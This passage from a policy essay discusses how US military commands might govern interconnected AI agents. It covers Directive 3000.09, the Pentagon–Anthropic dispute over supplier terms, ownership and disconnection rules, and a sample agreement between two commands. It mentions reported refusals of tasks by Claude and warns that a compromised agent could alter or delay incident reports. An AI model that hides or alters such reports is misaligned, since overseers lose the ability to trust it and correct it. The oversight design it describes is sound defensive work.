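The main American rule on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, with some exceptions, mainly for defensive and non-lethal systems. Combatant commanders must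 then use it in ways that match its testing, approval and operators' training.

The directive requires human judgement, which is a looser requirement than keeping a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, explains that a person can assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. The official who spoke to NOTUS said that a human operator had always been in the loop under the directive, but its text does not require this.

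The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, so it leaves out the fuel agents and the agents that Army Cyber Command wants to send into enemy networks. It covers weapons that cue or prioritise targets for an operator, but it may not cover a headquarters agent that does the same work, because that agent may not be part of any weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software which fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. House members' draft of the annual defence bill would require guidelines for AI that supports or materially influences decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That could cover A's intelligence agent if its reports are used for a strike.

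The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No revised text was public by early December. The Pentagon must notify Congress of any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

In April the military approved a revision of its targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV on the unpublished document. The revision calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

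Two other 2026 policies address parts of this problem. Under software guidance in force since 8 September, developers remain accountable for code that AI writes and must record which models and versions they used (MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). B could keep the same record for its agent. New contract language lets officials ask suppliers about training and safeguards, and gives a supplier 15 business days to answer a notice that a model's output may have broken federal rules on accuracy and neutrality (MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*). A duty officer who needs a faulty agent fixed before 0600 could not wait that long. No public Pentagon policy appears to establish who is responsible when one command's agent acts on another's request.

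The Pentagon does not always follow its own guidelines for responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office questioned officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after fielding, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage. The division that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February.

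### Owners for agents and connections

B and C can assign the duties themselves:

| Duty | Who holds it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Owning an agent | A named officer in the command that runs it | Keeps its registration, limits and tests current, and hands it over in writing on leaving the post |
| Owning a connection | An officer whom the senior commander appoints | Decides what may pass between the agents and when to test them again |
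| Disconnecting | The duty officer on either side | Acts at once, without asking |
| Reporting incidents | Whoever notices one | Telephones the other command, then writes a report |
| Keeping logs | An officer in each command outside the operations staff | Preserves the records and controls who sees them |

The connection between two agents needs its own owner because both agents can pass their own tests and still misunderstand each other. If the agents' owners share responsibility for the connection, each may assume that the other is handling it.

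Disconnecting should be easier than reconnecting, because a compromised connection can send trucks towards enemy guns, while a mistaken disconnection leaves the staffs using the telephone for an hour. Staffs should also report incidents by telephone, since a compromised agent could alter or delay the reports. Each command can send the other a digital fingerprint of its logs every day, which exposes later changes without revealing the contents.

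### One central network or agents held by units

The Pentagon is building common systems, including Agent Network, which its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, described as an interoperable network of agents, according to NDTV. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the planned command would bring scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters and begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission in the memo concerns unmanned systems, not the staff agents that B and C use.

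The strongest argument for a common network is that every command uses the same identities and message formats, and one team can see which agents relied on a false report. That team can also withdraw a faulty agent from every command at once. The weakness is that a faulty update from the team can spread just as widely.

Nichols makes the best case for units holding their own agents and models. In War on the Rocks, he argues that an agent running on a supplier's remote servers answers to both the unit and the supplier, although only one of them can be its commander. A unit with its own model can examine it, train it for local work and keep using it when the link fails or the supplier's contract ends. But the unit must also maintain and test the model, and Nichols acknowledges that the leading openly released models are Chinese.

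Units that build their own agents can also lose track of them. In June 2026 a defence intelligence security official called monitoring every agent's performance a major challenge, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. The article adds that governing them all will be nearly impossible. In the same article, Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, warned of a confident agent without "a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call".

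Some invented figures show how the risks differ. Suppose 20 commands use agents, and in any month a bad update has a 1 per cent chance of disabling the system that receives it. With one common system, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 20 commands lose their agents together. With 20 independent systems, the chance that at least one command loses its agents is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

or 18 per cent, but the other commands can nearly always help. The average number of commands affected is 0.2 a month either way. Separate systems lose this advantage if all the units download the same model, and small units with few engineers may have more failures.

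The work of tracking agents depends on which ones need it. Reviewing 100,000 agents for half an hour each month would take 50,000 hours, or about 333 people working full time at 150 hours a month. If only 2,000 of those agents can contact another command, reviewing just those would take about seven people. A sensible division is therefore to run identities, message formats and a register of connected agents centrally, while units keep their agents, their limits and a local model for when the network fails. Private drafting agents can get lighter checks until somebody wants to connect one.

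### The supplier's influence

The supplier's training affects what an agent refuses, how it reads an unclear order and how readily it stops, whoever runs the model. The June memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. By that definition, the company that trained a commercial model holds much of its steerability. The memorandum uses a separate term, controllability, for the ability to monitor and correct a system.

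The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how much say a supplier should have in how the military uses its AI. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept that language, and the company refused. On 3 March, he declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and the department then ordered its removal within 180 days.

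The government says it cannot depend on a supplier that rules out lawful military work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in November that Anthropic's terms excluded battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those exclusions are broader than the two prohibitions in the court's account. Anthropic argues that the designation gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

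The courts have split because the government issued two designations under different statutes. In August a federal court in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited tasks that Claude had reportedly refused, although Anthropic later resolved those problems.

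On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

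The majority's point about training would apply to any supplier. A company that accepts "any lawful use" has still trained habits into its model, so the clause does not ensure that B's agent will follow B's commander. Training and contract terms both limit how far an agent follows its commander's intent. The commander can read a written restriction in advance, but may discover a trained refusal only during an operation.

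The government can also withdraw a model from its own units. The removal order would have forced any command using Claude to replace it and repeat the tests. The June memorandum requires safeguards against suppliers disabling or materially changing a fielded system without federal approval, but these safeguards do not undo earlier training. It also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reports that many see this provision as a response to the Anthropic dispute. B should therefore read the supplier's terms, test the model on its own lawful tasks and keep a second tested model ready.

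### When an ally's agent joins

Two allied commands may have no common superior who can settle a dispute. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical coalition in which each nation's agents work under its own rules of engagement (orders on when and how its military may use force), classification system and chain of authority. A coalition agent combines the national agents' summaries, in ordinary language, to support joint decisions, and each nation carries out its part through its own commanders.

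Adding a new nation to the system changes who exchanges information with whom, possibly without any national authority having agreed, though engineers may treat it as one more connection. Richard and colleagues point out that the system's old boundary also marked what each nation answered for. The partners gain a more consistent picture, but each finds it harder to verify the information and oversee its own part.

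Suppose an allied command, E, has 20,000 litres of fuel that its government will release only for medical evacuation. The coalition agent adds this to C's 30,000 and tells B that 50,000 litres are available. B's agent then sends some of E's share to tanks, so E has supported combat in violation of its government's orders. To prevent this, E's restriction should be attached to the fuel data in a field that the coalition agent cannot remove. A joint delivery must satisfy every contributing nation's rules, just as a sub-agent's request must fit every permission above it. The coalition agent should only be able to request E's fuel, and an officer from E should be able to refuse.

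Classification rules may also stop A from showing E its drone footage. As with B, an officer at A then has to confirm the report, and should give their name so that E knows whom to question.

Allies have no common treaty on autonomous weapons to rely on. At a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries wanted to adopt binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia were among those that opposed this, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The countries agreed to spend two more years on proposals, which may turn out to be optional. Meanwhile, allies that want to connect agents for fires must write their own rules.

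### A connection agreement for B and C

B and C have a common superior, so their agreement can be short:

> AGREEMENT BETWEEN COMMAND B AND COMMAND C ON CONNECTING THEIR AGENTS
>
> 1. Purpose. B's operations agent may ask C's logistics agent for diesel. Neither commander gains authority over the other's units.
>
> 2. Limits. B's agent may request up to 40,000 litres a night, only for crossings on a list that Commander B has signed. C's agent may promise up to 30,000 litres a night and must keep 90,000 litres in reserve. Only Commander C or the senior commander may release the reserve.
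>
> 3. Messages. Every request states its quantity, unit, place, deadline in Greenwich time, classification and expiry. If the text conflicts with these fields, an officer decides. Only a signed reply with a quantity and delivery time commits C.
>
> 4. Approval. C's agent may reserve fuel and load trucks. An officer at C checks the destination and road, then approves each departure.
>
> 5. Cancellation. To cancel a request, B notifies every agent working on it. If the depot gate has not confirmed the cancellation within two minutes, B's duty officer telephones the gate. Trucks already on the road stop at the next safe point and await Commander C's orders.
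>
> 6. Lost links. If the identity provider is unreachable, B's agent may obtain up to 10,000 litres until 0600Z. Anything more requires a call between duty officers.
>
> 7. Owners. B and C each name an owner for their own agent. The senior commander names the owner of the connection.
>
> 8. Responsibility. Commander B is responsible for B's requests and for passing on other commands' reports with their sources and stated confidence. Commander C is responsible for C's promises, fuel and trucks. The senior commander is responsible for gaps in this agreement. A fault in a model does not cancel these duties.
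>
> 9. Disconnection. Either duty officer may disconnect the agents at once. Requests then go by telephone. The connection's owner may restore the link after both commands agree that the fault is fixed.
>
> 10. Incidents. Whoever suspects a compromise, a wrong delivery or a breach of limits, or a near miss of any of these, tells the other duty officer within 15 minutes and the connection's owner in writing within 24 hours.
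>
> 11. Logs. Each command keeps its messages, model versions, instructions and copies of agent memory for 90 days, or until any investigation ends. The commands exchange cryptographic hashes of their logs daily. Either may ask for a replay. The command holding the records runs it with an observer from the other.
>
> 12. Changes. Each command gives notice before it changes a model, tool, permission or supplier, and suspends the affected work until new tests pass. No other agent, including an ally's, may join without both commanders' written consent.
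>
> 13. Expiry. This agreement ends after 90 days unless both commanders renew it on the basis of new tests.
>
> Signed: Commander B, Commander C. Approved: the senior commander. Date.
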